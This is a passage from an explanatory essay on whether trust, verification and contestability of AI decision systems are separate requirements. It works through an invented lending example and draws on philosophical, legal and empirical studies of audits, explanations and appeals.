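# Trust, verification and contestability as requirements on AI systems

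## What trust, verification and contestability mean

People commonly ask for trust, verification and contestability when an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes or shapes decisions about them. They want to be able to depend on the system, check what its makers and operators say about it, and challenge a decision that looks wrong. These demands come up wherever organisations use such systems to judge individuals, for instance in lending, hiring and parole. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists who write about them often use the same words in different senses.

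An invented example helps distinguish the senses. Suppose a lender uses a machine-learned model to decide 100,000 loan applications a year, approving 70,000 and refusing 30,000. The lender says publicly that the model predicts repayment accurately and takes no account of ethnicity. One refused applicant believes the decision is wrong, because she has a steady income and is fairly sure she would have repaid.

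Her case raises three questions. Should people depend on this lender and its model? Is what the lender says about the model true? Was this refusal right? A yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the others. A model can predict repayment well across 100,000 applications and still be wrong about her, and everything the lender says publicly about its model can be true even if nobody should use the model for lending.

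### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust* is a willingness to depend on someone or something despite the risk that they will let you down. Management researchers define it similarly, as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable", which *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) lists alongside definitions from economics and computer science. Trust requires this risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, past a certain point, the more you monitor and constrain someone, the less you can be said to trust them.

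*Trustworthiness* is the set of qualities that make a person or system deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts them. Borrowers may, for example, trust a lender that lacks these qualities. In a person, they include at least competence and willingness to do what the person is trusted to do. European policy documents set a broader standard for AI systems. *Update Opacity* (2026) explains that, under this standard, a system that works correctly is reliable, but trustworthiness also includes accountability, privacy and human oversight.

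*Reliance* is acting on a system's output, whether or not one trusts the system. A clerk at the lender who sends out refusals because the model's scores are low relies on the model, even if he privately distrusts it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on people who take advice from AI, notes that someone may trust a system very little and still have to rely on it. The refused applicant bears the risk without having decided to trust or rely on the model. She did not choose it, receives no advice from it, and can avoid it only by borrowing elsewhere.

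Trust and reliance can also differ when measured. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty changed how far people relied on an AI system but not how far they trusted it. Partly for this reason, many researchers now aim for *appropriate* reliance, meaning that people follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Neither high trust nor a good record guarantees this. A clerk who always follows a model that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, but he has shown no ability to spot the model's errors.

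Philosophers also question whether anyone can trust a machine at all. Most hold that trust requires something more than reliance, and Annette Baier takes the possibility of betrayal as the sign of this extra element. People rely on alarm clocks, but an alarm clock that breaks has not betrayed anybody. Simion and Kelp reply that a tool has functions, that functions bring norms, and that a tool meeting those norms can count as trustworthy. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses their reply but doubts that a tool can have obligations in the required sense. The dispute matters little in the loan case, because the lender behind the model can certainly betray people.

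### Verification and audit

*Verification* means establishing, by evidence or proof, that a stated claim about a system is true. The wording of the claim matters. "Our model is fair" is hard to check, but someone with access to the model can check "Our model does not take ethnicity as an input." Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, reserve "verifiable claim" for a statement that could turn out false and on which evidence and argument can bear.

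They distinguish this fairly loose sense from *formal* verification, a mathematical proof that a technical claim holds under certain assumptions. With a suitable model, the lender could prove that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, all else equal. Nobody can prove that the model will predict repayment well next year. Lenders usually gather evidence for that by keeping some past loans out of the training data, running the finished model on them and counting the errors. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, spell out the conditions under which such a test is a good guide, including a large enough test set and future cases from the same distribution as past ones.

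The lender learns whether the 70,000 loans it made were repaid, but it never learns whether the 30,000 people it refused would have repaid. Its claim to accuracy therefore has the least direct support for the group that includes our applicant.

An *audit* is verification by a party independent of the system's developer or user, though usage varies here too. The 2020 report also counts reviews by a company's own staff, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes measuring a company's practices against outside standards as well as checking its claims. The paper argues for independent auditors because a company knows its own system but has a stake in the verdict, whereas outsiders may have no stake but usually see only what is public. An independent auditor with access to confidential material can know the system without having a stake in the verdict. The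 paper is about developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but its reasoning also applies to a lender.

Some definitions build verification into the other terms. *Update Opacity* quotes a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC that defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". Brundage and colleagues, in a 2020 report, use "trust" for the confidence that one party gains in another's claims through evidence, but add that verifiable claims are only a part of trustworthy development. If "trustworthy" partly means verifiable, a lender whose conduct nobody can check cannot be trustworthy, however well it behaves. Under the definitions given above, such a lender could still be trustworthy, so whether trust needs verification remains an open question.

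### Contestability and recourse

The *decision subject* is the person a decision is about. *Contestability* is her ability to challenge the decision and have it reviewed and, if wrong, reversed. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers a practical test, which is whether she can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense in publicly declared terms.

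*Recourse* is advice on what the applicant could change to get a better decision next time, and it assumes the first decision was correct. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestation by what the applicant believes. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she was a bad risk and wants to become a good one, while an applicant who contests the decision maintains that she was a good risk all along.

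One piece of information can sometimes serve both purposes. Suppose the lender writes that it would have approved the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of which changes to the input would have changed the decision. She can read it as advice to earn more. But if the lender recorded her income as $6,000 too low, she can use the same statement to challenge the decision.

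Authors disagree about how much "contestability" covers. Huang and Grote define it narrowly. For them, a decision is contestable when its subject receives information she can use as grounds for demanding that it be revoked. They distinguish information that is enough to trigger a review from information that is enough to overturn the decision. The wrong income figure is enough to trigger a review, and it is enough to overturn the decision if the model approves the applicant once the figure is corrected. Huang and Grote require only enough to trigger a review, but the applicant still has to find the error, whereas developers and lenders have to show that the model as a whole is reliable. Other authors, including Pi, Lichner and colleagues in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), use the word broadly, for challenges to an entire system or the conditions behind it.

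Freiesleben and colleagues give definitions that help clarify what makes a loan refusal wrong. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with features x (income, debts, payment history) repays, and let τ be the threshold above which the lender lends, say 90%.

- The *normatively correct* decision is to lend if this applicant would in fact repay and to refuse if she would not.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is to lend if p(x) > τ and otherwise to refuse.
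- The *actual* decision uses the model's estimate of p and the features the lender has on file, and either of these may be off.

Say the model gives our applicant an 85% chance of repaying and the lender refuses her. If people with her features actually repay 94% of the time, the refusal is epistemically wrong, and the lender has unknowingly broken its own rule. If 85% is the right figure, the refusal follows the rule, but she would probably still have repaid.

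The second situation would be common. If the 30,000 refused applicants had on average a 70% chance of repaying, about 21,000 of them would have repaid, even if the model estimated every probability perfectly. The lender accepts those errors when it sets the threshold. Both kinds of correctness take the lender's standards as given, but an applicant might reasonably object to the standards themselves, for example by arguing that a 90% threshold is too strict.

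### What the lender can disclose, and to whom

"Transparency" covers several different disclosures, and someone who needs one of them may have no use for another.

| What the lender can disclose | In the loan case | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and responsibility | Who built the model, who answers for it, why the lender uses it | The public, applicants, regulators |
| Test results | Error rates, overall and by group; known limits | Regulators, auditors, researchers |
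| Model internals | Code, training data, the numbers the model has learned | Auditors and regulators with the necessary expertise |
| The data on one person | The income, debts and payment history in her file | The applicant |
| The reasons for one decision | What in her file led to the refusal, and what would have changed it | The applicant and whoever reviews her case |

Official documents have not settled who should get what information about AI systems. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compares seven laws, standards and guidelines, including the European Union's AI Act. All seven require transparency to suit its audience, but only four name testing or auditing organisations as an audience, and only two clearly name regulators. No two of the seven have fully compatible concepts of transparency.

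In *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (2020), the philosopher Joel Walmsley distinguishes outward from functional transparency. *Outward transparency* is openness about who built and runs a system, for what purpose and under what rules. It also includes honest reporting of what the system can and cannot do, and telling people when they are dealing with a machine. *Functional transparency* is openness about how a system turns its inputs into outputs. It may concern the model in general (how much income counts compared with existing debt) or a single output (why a particular applicant scored 85%).

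A full account of how the model works in general, together with her file, would explain her score. The lender might also be able to explain her score without one, if a single extreme entry in the file plainly drove it. The data in her file doesn't fit either label very well, because it is an input, and the lender can show it to her without revealing anything about how the model works.

Outward transparency mostly requires honesty. Functional transparency is much harder, and even an honest lender may be unable to achieve it, because a machine-learned model can be opaque to its own makers. People write the rules of a conventional program, but in machine learning they supply data (here, records of past loans) and a training procedure finds the patterns. The result may be a huge collection of numbers that predicts repayment well but contains nothing a loan officer would recognise as a reason.

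*Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) takes up the sociologist Jenna Burrell's point that deliberate secrecy and an audience's lack of technical knowledge can also make a system opaque. If a lender kept a very simple model secret, a refused applicant would know as little about it as if it were incomprehensible.

### The dispute

Some writers hold that trust, verification and contestability are separate requirements, each needing its own kind of transparency. Walmsley, for example, suggests that people can contest a decision even when nobody can explain how the system reached it. Others hold that the three depend on one another so closely that designers and legislators cannot separate them. Much of the disagreement is about whether checks and rights of appeal lead people to trust a system, whether explanations enable people to challenge decisions, and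 whether verification by experts could replace challenges by individuals.

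## The case for treating them as three separate requirements

Writers who separate trust, verification and contestability usually start from what people want information for. Someone deciding whether to apply for a loan uses information differently from someone checking the lender's error rate or disputing a refusal. Huang and Grote give the most careful account of these differences, though they use their own categories.

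### Three purposes

Huang and Grote distinguish justification, recourse and contestability. To *justify* a model is to show that using it at all is defensible, for everyone subject to its decisions. Justification covers reliability, fairness, privacy and, for a public body, legitimacy. The evidence for reliability is the model's record over many cases. A lender can count the model's errors on held-back loans without learning how the model works, so opacity does not prevent the lender from assessing reliability.

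Applicants can't do such testing themselves, so Huang and Grote propose a division of labour. Experts produce the grounds for relying on the model through documentation, validation, audits and monitoring after launch. Everyone else is entitled to assurance that those grounds exist and meet proper standards, much as laypeople rely on institutions to vouch for scientific results.

A challenge concerns one past decision. The burden of proof moves from the lender to the applicant, and the two become opponents. The applicant suspects an error, and the lender may have reason to hide it, since its discovery could damage trust in the lender or expose it to liability. Recourse also concerns one person, but it concerns a future decision and assumes cooperation, with the applicant trusting that the lender's advice accurately reflects how the model works.

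This affects which information is useful to her. Many counterfactuals are true of any refusal, and somebody has to choose which ones to send. If the lender chooses, an applicant planning her next application may lose little, and she gains if it picks the easiest change. But an applicant with a grievance could lose her whole case, because the lender can leave out whatever would embarrass it. Planning also requires information about things she can change, such as her savings, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns things she can't, such as her age or ethnicity. A single counterfactual can sometimes serve both purposes, as the one about misrecorded income described earlier does, so Huang and Grote go too far in concluding that we can't hope for one that will. But they are probably right about discrimination.

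An AI system's good overall record doesn't settle whether an individual complaint about it is correct. In one example, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The pattern behind the prediction is reasonable, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which people tend to have too much iron. The pattern therefore doesn't fit him, and his complaint can be correct even if the model is 95% accurate.

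Trust and verification don't appear in this scheme under those names, but both belong to justification. Experts verify a model when they produce the grounds for relying on it. Once the public receives the assurance, it can reasonably trust the model. Both requirements concern the model as a whole and differ mainly in who is involved. Huang and Grote therefore offer a good argument for separating contestability from the other two, but a much weaker one for separating trust from verification.

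Some of the separation also comes from how Huang and Grote define their terms. They note that Dishaw, another philosopher, thinks that justifying an algorithmic decision must include giving the reasons for that particular decision, which would bring the individual case back into justification. Alfrink and colleagues define contestability so broadly that it includes many of the concerns that Huang and Grote treat as part of justification. Huang and Grote reply that keeping the two goals apart helps in working out which explanations and safeguards to build. They also assume that no human takes part in the decision. Where a loan officer has the final say, an applicant may also need to know how the officer used the score.

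### Challenging a decision nobody can explain

Walmsley separates contestability from something else, namely functional transparency. He calls the proposal tentative and doesn't set it out in numbered steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. People want functional transparency largely for the sake of fairness, justice and impartiality.
2. With many machine-learned systems they can't have it, and sometimes they shouldn't. Job applicants who know how a CV screener works can cheat it, for instance by adding "Oxford" in invisible white text.
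3. A person can challenge a decision as mistaken or unfair without knowing exactly how the system reached it.
4. Challenges can lead to the correction of mistaken and unfair decisions.
5. So where functional transparency is out of reach, contestability can still secure some of what people wanted it for.

Step 3 looks obviously true in ordinary life. To dispute an exam mark, a student needs her script, the marking scheme and a second examiner, but not a theory of what the first examiner was thinking.

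Step 4 depends on what form the challenge takes, and Walmsley describes three. A human can stay in charge of the decision, as when a judge treats a computed risk score as one piece of evidence and also hears the defendant's case against it. Developers can ask users what they find fair while building the system. A system that learns from feedback can use a challenge as an error signal and adjust.

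Only human review gives the refused applicant a chance to have the decision reversed. Feedback during development comes before there is a decision to dispute, and an error signal improves later decisions without changing hers. In lending, the signal would also be one-sided. Walmsley suggests feeding back whether people repaid loans they were predicted to default on, but a lender that acts on such a prediction never makes the loan. The argument therefore depends mostly on human review, which he concedes can be slow and introduce the reviewer's own biases.

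Our applicant could sometimes win a review while knowing nothing about how the model works. If the lender shows her the file and it understates her income by $6,000, a payslip is enough to prove the error. If the file is right, she can bring evidence that the model never had, such as years of rent paid on time, and ask a loan officer to reassess her against the lender's own threshold. If she suspects ethnic discrimination, she can compare results with other applicants. Journalists at ProPublica did something similar with COMPAS, a program that some US states use to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The company behind it kept its calculations secret, but the journalists found, as Walmsley recounts, that COMPAS had wrongly labelled black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones.

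One much harder case is the applicant whom the model scores at 85% when people with her features actually repay 94% of the time. Her file contains no mistake and nothing about the refusal looks odd, so she has no way of finding the error. A loan officer might approve her on a second look, but only if the officer judges risk better than the model does. Walmsley himself points out that a single discriminatory decision is harder to establish than a general pattern, because it usually has another plausible explanation.

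Past cases give some idea of how much evidence challengers need. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025 and coded how much evidence the challengers obtained. Those who obtained none won 1 of 11 resolved cases. Those with partial access won 56 of 58; they had outputs or could infer patterns from aggregate data, but lacked the inputs or the logic. Those with full access won 45 of 51, and all six losses were claims against online platforms that a US statute shields from liability. In one successful case, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law showed from patterns in the outputs that a company's hiring software filtered out applicants over 55. The company settled for $365,000.

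This fits Walmsley's claim that challengers don't need an account of how the system works, but it suggests that they do need evidence. The percentages deserve little weight. Stewart accepts that the gap almost certainly reflects selection effects, since lawyers tend to turn away people who can't prove their case.

The coding adds to the problem, because one researcher did all of it and the paper's tables are inconsistent on a few cases. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could state a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if they made only general claims. People with specific claims tend to have better cases, so some of the gap comes from the coding rule. Few of the winners were lone applicants. Government agencies and well-resourced public-interest organisations brought 85 of the resolved cases, and they had evidence in every one.

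American health insurance provides a rougher check, but on many more cases. Insurers often require patients to get approval before treatment. Under Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of public insurance mainly for older people, patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of refusals in 2024. Insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. For 2025, *Where prior authorization stands*, from Becker's, gives reversal rates of 67% for Medicare Advantage and 47% and 43% in two other insurance markets. These figures cover all refusals, not just algorithmic ones, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Still, insurers evidently reverse many refusals when they review a patient's case again.

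*The explanation dialogues* (2025) takes the opposite position to Walmsley. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people contest certain automated decisions, and the paper treats understanding how the model works and why it reached the decision as a precondition for doing so. The cases won on outputs alone suggest that people can contest a decision without that understanding. The position is more persuasive as a claim about what an applicant is owed, because someone with an accurate file and nobody to compare herself with has few other grounds for a challenge.

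Walmsley's argument therefore succeeds for some kinds of error and not for others. Even where it succeeds, the applicant needs to know that a particular lender made a decision, what data it used and whom to write to. The argument also does not settle how contestability relates to trust and verification.

### Testing independence on the loan case

Three yes-or-no properties are logically independent if all eight combinations of them are possible. In this test, the lender is trusted if most local people would willingly depend on it, verified if an auditor has confirmed its public claims about accuracy and ethnicity, and contestable if a refused applicant can get a review from someone with the power to reverse the decision.

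| Trusted | Verified | Contestable | How the lender could get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The audit and the reviews both work, and people know it. |
| Yes | Yes | No | A reassuring audit is public, but every refusal is final. |
| Yes | No | Yes | Nobody has checked the model, but the manager of this old local firm reopens any disputed refusal. |
| Yes | No | No | A good advertising campaign has won people over. |
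| No | Yes | Yes | The audit and the reviews both work, but people remember a scandal from ten years ago. |
| No | Yes | No | The claims are true, but people resent a lender that won't hear them out. |
| No | No | Yes | A new lender turns auditors away, but the law obliges it to review disputed refusals. |
| No | No | No | The lender has no audit, no reviews and a bad name. |

Each of these cases is logically possible, so having one or two of the properties never guarantees the rest. For example, a regulator who has arranged an audit still has to check whether applicants can appeal.

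The result depends on the definitions, though. Trust is easy to separate from the other two requirements because it is an attitude, which advertising alone can produce. Some rows look doubtful if trust is replaced with trustworthiness. The broad European standard for trustworthiness includes accountability, so a lender that hears no appeals could hardly meet it.

Verification and contestability are clearly separate only for claims about the model as a whole. A reviewer who confirms an error in the applicant's recorded income has verified a claim about one file. Logically independent requirements can also be correlated. A person can be tall without being heavy, or heavy without being tall, but tall people usually weigh more.

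### Who asks, and what would answer them

The separating view is more useful to a designer when it specifies the information that each requirement calls for. In the loan case, the list might look like this, with recourse added for comparison:

| Requirement | Who asks | About what | What would answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | People deciding whether to borrow | The lender and its conduct over time | Who answers for the model, its known limits, and a credible assurance that competent people have checked it |
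| Verification | Auditors, regulators, researchers | A stated claim about the model | Test results, the list of inputs, access to the model and its data |
| Contestability | A refused applicant and whoever reviews her case | One past decision | Her file, the lender's threshold, the grounds for refusal, and the name of someone who can reverse it |
| Recourse | A refused applicant who accepts the decision | Her next application | Changes within her power that would lead to approval |

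In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) drew up a much longer list for a real AI recruitment tool, which they assessed before a municipality integrated it into its hiring. They consider a system transparent to people in a given role to the degree that it can answer the questions those people legitimately have. They wrote 24 questions for five roles, including candidates, recruiters and the assessor who hears appeals, and compared the existing hiring process with three ways of adding the tool.

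The appeals assessor has to ask, among other things, whether the outcome would have differed on the facts the candidate raises, and whether staff followed the proper procedure. Before the tool was introduced, the assessor could partly answer the first question from the records, but not the second, because staff had decided things in informal meetings that left only personal notes and rough scores. Once the tool's scores replaced the staff's own initial scoring, the assessor could partly answer the second question from the records, but could no longer answer the first at all.

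### What different groups want disclosed

For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 end-users, 94 people who build AI systems or products, and 56 policymakers about generative AI. They also held a focus group with end-users. All three groups surveyed said accuracy and the protection of personal data mattered most to them when using these tools.

Only 28% of end-users said that current practice reflected their needs very well, against 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Just 29% of end-users knew of or had used system cards, the documents developers publish to describe a system and its limitations, compared with 73% of builders.

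Respondents rated all 13 kinds of disclosure in the survey as important, which isn't very informative because they didn't have to choose between them. When they had to pick three for an everyday, low-stakes task, 74% chose an explanation and 64% chose sources, while only 6% chose an independent audit and 8% chose recourse, which seems to mean some way of seeking redress. But they were assessing a chatbot's answer, and nobody had refused them anything. Someone refused a loan would get little help from a list of sources, so the low figures for audits and recourse don't necessarily mean that people care little about verification or contestability.

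Their choices also changed with the task, which seems to have mattered at least as much as their role. When the scenario became a health question, the share of end-users who wanted to know the system's limits of use rose from 12% to 44%. When builders had to choose between AI models, the share who picked at least one governance item, such as audits, benchmarks or training data, rose from 56% to 77%. Policymakers showed no such shift, perhaps because their scenario still had them assessing a chatbot's answer.

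Australian government agencies must publish statements about their use of AI under a policy introduced in August 2024 and revised in December 2025 (*The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, 2026). In *AI Transparency*, Bano and Zowghi (2026) analysed 92 of these statements, grouping stakeholders by their exposure to risk, control over decisions and involvement. Most agencies followed the required structure, and they consistently met the criteria that serve people with a lot of control. The policy had fewer criteria relevant to people at high risk with little control, and agencies addressed those criteria less substantively, so clearer writing alone wouldn't fix this gap. Because the study only analysed documents, it can't establish whether the people at risk would use the missing information.

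*So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 employees of one large technology company. All had built multi-agent systems, in which several programs based on language models divide up a task and communicate. The interviewees thought that developers needed to see a system's inner workings to trace faults, that users needed to know what it can't do and see proof that it works, and that governance required records of data use and known biases. Naik and colleagues warn that these needs can conflict. Details that help a developer may confuse a user, and a summary written for users may omit what a compliance auditor needs.

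The catch-22 in the title is a timing problem that one interviewee described. Transparency matters for long-term trust, but prospective customers first want to know that the system works, so they demand transparency only once they rely on the system. Because the study interviewed 13 people from a single employer, it is more a source of ideas than a measurement. The interviewees were also partly guessing at what users and auditors want.

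### Different requirements or only different audiences?

Someone could accept all these findings but deny that the requirements are separate, since different people may need the same facts about a system in different forms. BAIR's Responsible AI Initiative, at the University of California, Berkeley, compares transparency to a building's documentation, where occupants need signs, operators need blueprints and inspectors need compliance reports.

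If the three requirements differ only in audience, rewriting the information one group already has should satisfy another. A plain-English page based on the lender's audit report could give a prospective borrower much of what she needs, and end-users' unfamiliarity with system cards looks like a problem that rewriting could solve. But no rewriting of the report would help the refused applicant, because it contains nothing about her file and reading it wouldn't get the decision corrected.

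By this test, contestability is a separate requirement, while trust and verification look more like one requirement with two audiences. This matches where they fall in Huang and Grote's scheme. But trust and verification don't overlap completely. A borrower might believe everything in the audit and still expect the lender to cheat her if she fell behind on her payments, because an audit of the model doesn't cover the lender's intentions.

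Separate requirements can still depend on the same records. In the recruitment case, Brännström and colleagues traced many of the unanswered questions to two defects. The tool's provider sometimes used outsourced human scorers without disclosing it, and the municipality kept no proper record of its informal decisions. Together, these defects affected candidates, managers and the appeals assessor. After the assessment, the municipality began to log informal decisions, and the provider had to disclose which candidates humans had scored. Each change helped people in several roles who were asking different questions.

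## The case that they cannot be kept apart

The shared records in the recruitment case are one reason to doubt that designers can deal with trust, verification and contestability one at a time. Writers who doubt it give several other reasons, but they don't all make the same claim, since "the three blur together" can mean at least four things.

| What "they blur" can mean | In the loan case | What would count against it |
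|---|---|---|
| The words overlap in meaning | Part of being "contestable" is letting auditors in | Workable definitions that don't overlap |
| One requirement needs another | The applicant can't dispute the lender's reasons unless someone can check them | People who successfully challenge decisions without any such check |
| One mechanism serves several requirements | A public defence of the model reassures borrowers and gives applicants something to dispute | Evidence that what reassures people also discourages challenges |
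| Institutions mix them in practice | One office handles appeals, complaints and fault reports | Organisations that run these separately and lose nothing |

Only the claim about meaning casts doubt on whether there are three requirements. Someone who makes any of the other claims can accept that there are three and argue about how they are connected.

### Definitions that overlap

Alfrink and colleagues, whom Huang and Grote quote, write that contestability "helps to protect against fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate, and unjust algorithmic decision-making". It does this by giving decision subjects a procedure through which the people in control can intervene. This alone doesn't make contestability and accountability a single requirement, because a protection against unaccountable decisions is not itself accountability.

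Contestability overlaps with verification in Alfrink and colleagues' framework, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (Hirsbrunner and Kleemann, 2025) summarises as including explanations and human review, but also quality assurance before and after launch and oversight by third parties. On this view, a lender that turned auditors away would be less contestable, even if it reversed every mistaken refusal.

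Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, also define the word broadly. They want contestability to let people dispute outcomes, to help organisations find blind spots by studying what people dispute, and to make clear who answers for a system. They then put the definition into symbols. For a system A, they distinguish two conditions:

- *Explanation-level contestability*: for every decision and every stakeholder s, there is an explanation that s, given s's abilities, can turn into a challenge.
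- *System-level contestability*: for every stakeholder s, there is some input x such that a challenge to the decision A(x) succeeds.

The overall measure adds these together with a third term:

Contest(A) = α · (explanation level) + β · (system level) + γ · minₛ SR(A, s)

Here SR(A, s) is the rate at which stakeholder s's challenges succeed, and α, β and γ are weights. Taking the minimum over stakeholders means a lender cannot make up for failing one group by serving the others well.

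In this scheme, a challenge succeeds if it corrects the decision or changes the system, and triggering an audit counts as a change. So if our applicant's complaint led to an audit but she was still refused the loan, her challenge would count as successful. Verification and contestability do overlap in meaning here, but because she would still have no loan, the overlap looks like a flaw in the definition.

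The success rate causes a separate problem. A careful lender that reverses only 5% of disputed refusals, because nearly all its refusals were right, would score lower on the third term than a careless lender that reverses 60%.

Moreira and colleagues also propose a questionnaire that produces a score from 0 to 1 based on eight properties, including explainability, traceability and auditing. The auditing item covers audits of how the system handles challenges, not of the model's accuracy. An auditor who confirms that a lender's appeals process works has verified a claim about contestability, which is an ordinary case of one requirement supporting another.

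*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) broadens "transparency" instead. It argues that most explanations of AI are too technical for lay people, cover only the model and not its surroundings, and give nobody the power to change anything. *Meaningful transparency*, as the paper defines it, has to be technically feasible, connect with people's lives and support action. A lender that published everything but heard no appeals would fail this standard.

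Writers who separate the requirements can fairly reply to all these definitions that using a word broadly does not remove the narrower distinctions, which people still need names for. A regulator who learns that a lender scored 0.7 for contestability still has to ask whether it reverses mistaken refusals, because a lender could score zero on that point and still get 0.7 overall.

But Huang and Grote's narrow definition also has gaps. They would probably treat an objection to the 90% threshold itself as a question about justifying the model, which they leave to experts. Our applicant would then have nothing to contest, even though an 80% threshold would have got her the loan.

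Huang and Grote also put the burden of proof on the applicant, whereas Hirsbrunner and Kleemann think the operator should have to show that the decision was fair and followed the relevant norms. If the law puts the burden on the lender, the lender has to verify something whenever an applicant challenges a decision. One of Huang and Grote's main contrasts between justifying a model and contesting a decision therefore depends on how legislators assign the burden of proof.

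### A chain of dependence

Timothée Schmude, Le Goff, Viard and colleagues (2025) draw on the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission to argue that trustworthiness needs transparency, transparency comes through explanation, and explanation enables people to contest decisions.

The chain seems to lead from trustworthiness to contestability, but its links are of different kinds. If trustworthiness *needs* transparency, there is no trustworthiness without it. If transparency *comes through* explanation, there may be other routes, such as publishing test results. And if explanation *enables* contestation, it may only make contestation easier. Even on the strictest reading, in which each link is a necessary condition, all that follows is this:

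- trustworthy → transparent → explained
- contestable → explained

Trustworthiness and contestability would share a precondition, but neither would need the other. Connecting them requires defining trustworthiness to include accountability, as European policy documents do.

The strictest reading is also hard to defend. Moreira and colleagues write that "without explainability, contestation becomes arbitrary", but they accept that people can sometimes contest decisions without a full explanation by using patterns in the outcomes. Many of the successful challengers in Stewart's collection of cases did this. Freiesleben and colleagues also question the link between explanation and contestation, arguing that explanations support only the more basic kinds of challenge.

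Schmude and colleagues also interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and gave them a sorting task with 40 cards. The discussion centred on CAF, the French family benefits agency, which uses an algorithm to choose which recipients to investigate for possible fraud. The interviews produced three distinctions:

- A *descriptive* explanation gives an account of how the system reached its output, while a *normative* one gives the grounds on which the decision is supposed to be right.
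- People can contest a decision through *judicial* channels, meaning the courts, or through *non-judicial* ones, such as a complaint to the agency.
- Contestation can be *individual* or *collective*.

Auditing was also one of the clusters under contestability. With 14 participants, the study can show how some specialists organise these ideas, but not whether benefit recipients need explanations to win their cases.

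The difference between descriptive and normative explanation makes the chain more plausible. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) argues that contesting a decision requires transparency about its rationale as well as about the system. If the lender tells our applicant that debt contributed 30% of her score, she can do little with the figure. If it tells her that it refuses people with large debts because they tend to default, she can reply that her debt is a student loan with payments tied to her income.

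Collective contestation creates more trouble for the separating view, which treats a challenge as a dispute about one past decision. If the model gives the applicant an 85% chance of repaying, but people with her features repay 94% of the time, she can't discover the error on her own. Even if she borrows elsewhere and repays, that proves almost nothing, since repayment was already likely at 85%.

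Suppose an association finds 400 people with her features who borrowed elsewhere after the lender refused them, and 376 of them repaid. If the model's 85% estimate were right, about 340 would have repaid, and the chance of 376 or more repaying would be below one in a million. The association would still have to show that the rival lenders hadn't simply picked the best of the refused applicants, but it would have a serious case. It would have built that case by testing a claim about the model, so its challenge would rest on verification.

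Defenders of separation can reply that two things can be distinct even when one depends on the other, as a car depends on fuel. The association tested the model and then used the result to demand new decisions for its members. It could have tested the model without demanding anything.

The reply is correct and refutes the claim that there is only one requirement, but it doesn't show that legislators can safely handle the requirements separately. A law could give auditors confidential access to the model and give applicants a right of appeal, without ever letting applicants see the auditors' findings. It would provide for both verification and contestability, but our applicant would still lose because the evidence she needed would be in an audit report she couldn't see.

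Some writers also think that trustworthiness depends on contestability. *Contestable AI gives citizens more control over smart technology* (Alfrink, 2023) discusses the camera cars that Dutch cities use to monitor public space. It presents letting citizens object to a system throughout the system's life as a way to make government AI worthy of trust. This is a claim about what makes trust deserved, and whether people would trust such systems more is a separate, empirical question.

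### Reasons for the particular decision

Dishaw's view, which Huang and Grote report, would make the requirements harder to separate. If justifying a decision requires the reasons for that particular decision, the lender can't justify refusing our applicant by pointing to the model's record on 100,000 other cases. It has to tell her why it refused her, and she would use those same reasons to challenge the refusal.

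One can try to keep both positions by treating them as answers to different questions. Huang and Grote ask whether using the model is defensible, while Dishaw asks what justifies a particular decision. Similarly, a country can have good grounds for using juries even though each conviction still needs its own evidence.

But the two questions are connected. If every refusal needs reasons and the lender can't extract any from its model, then using the model means making thousands of unjustified decisions, which seems hard to defend. So on Dishaw's view, a regulator couldn't approve an opaque model on its test results and wait until someone appeals to work out the reasons.

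Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject the premise. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified individual decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to justify something as weighty as a right.

Explanations could be worth requiring even if they rarely revealed a mistake. If 0.5% of the lender's 30,000 refusals a year were mistakes that only an explanation would reveal, 150 people a year would be affected at that lender alone, and legal systems often grant rights to protect people from rare but serious errors. The objection is stronger when it rests on cost. If the money needed to explain every refusal would prevent more than 150 errors when spent on testing, most applicants would be better off with the testing. But someone who thinks each person is owed reasons won't accept a lower error rate instead.

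### Explanation in place of disclosure

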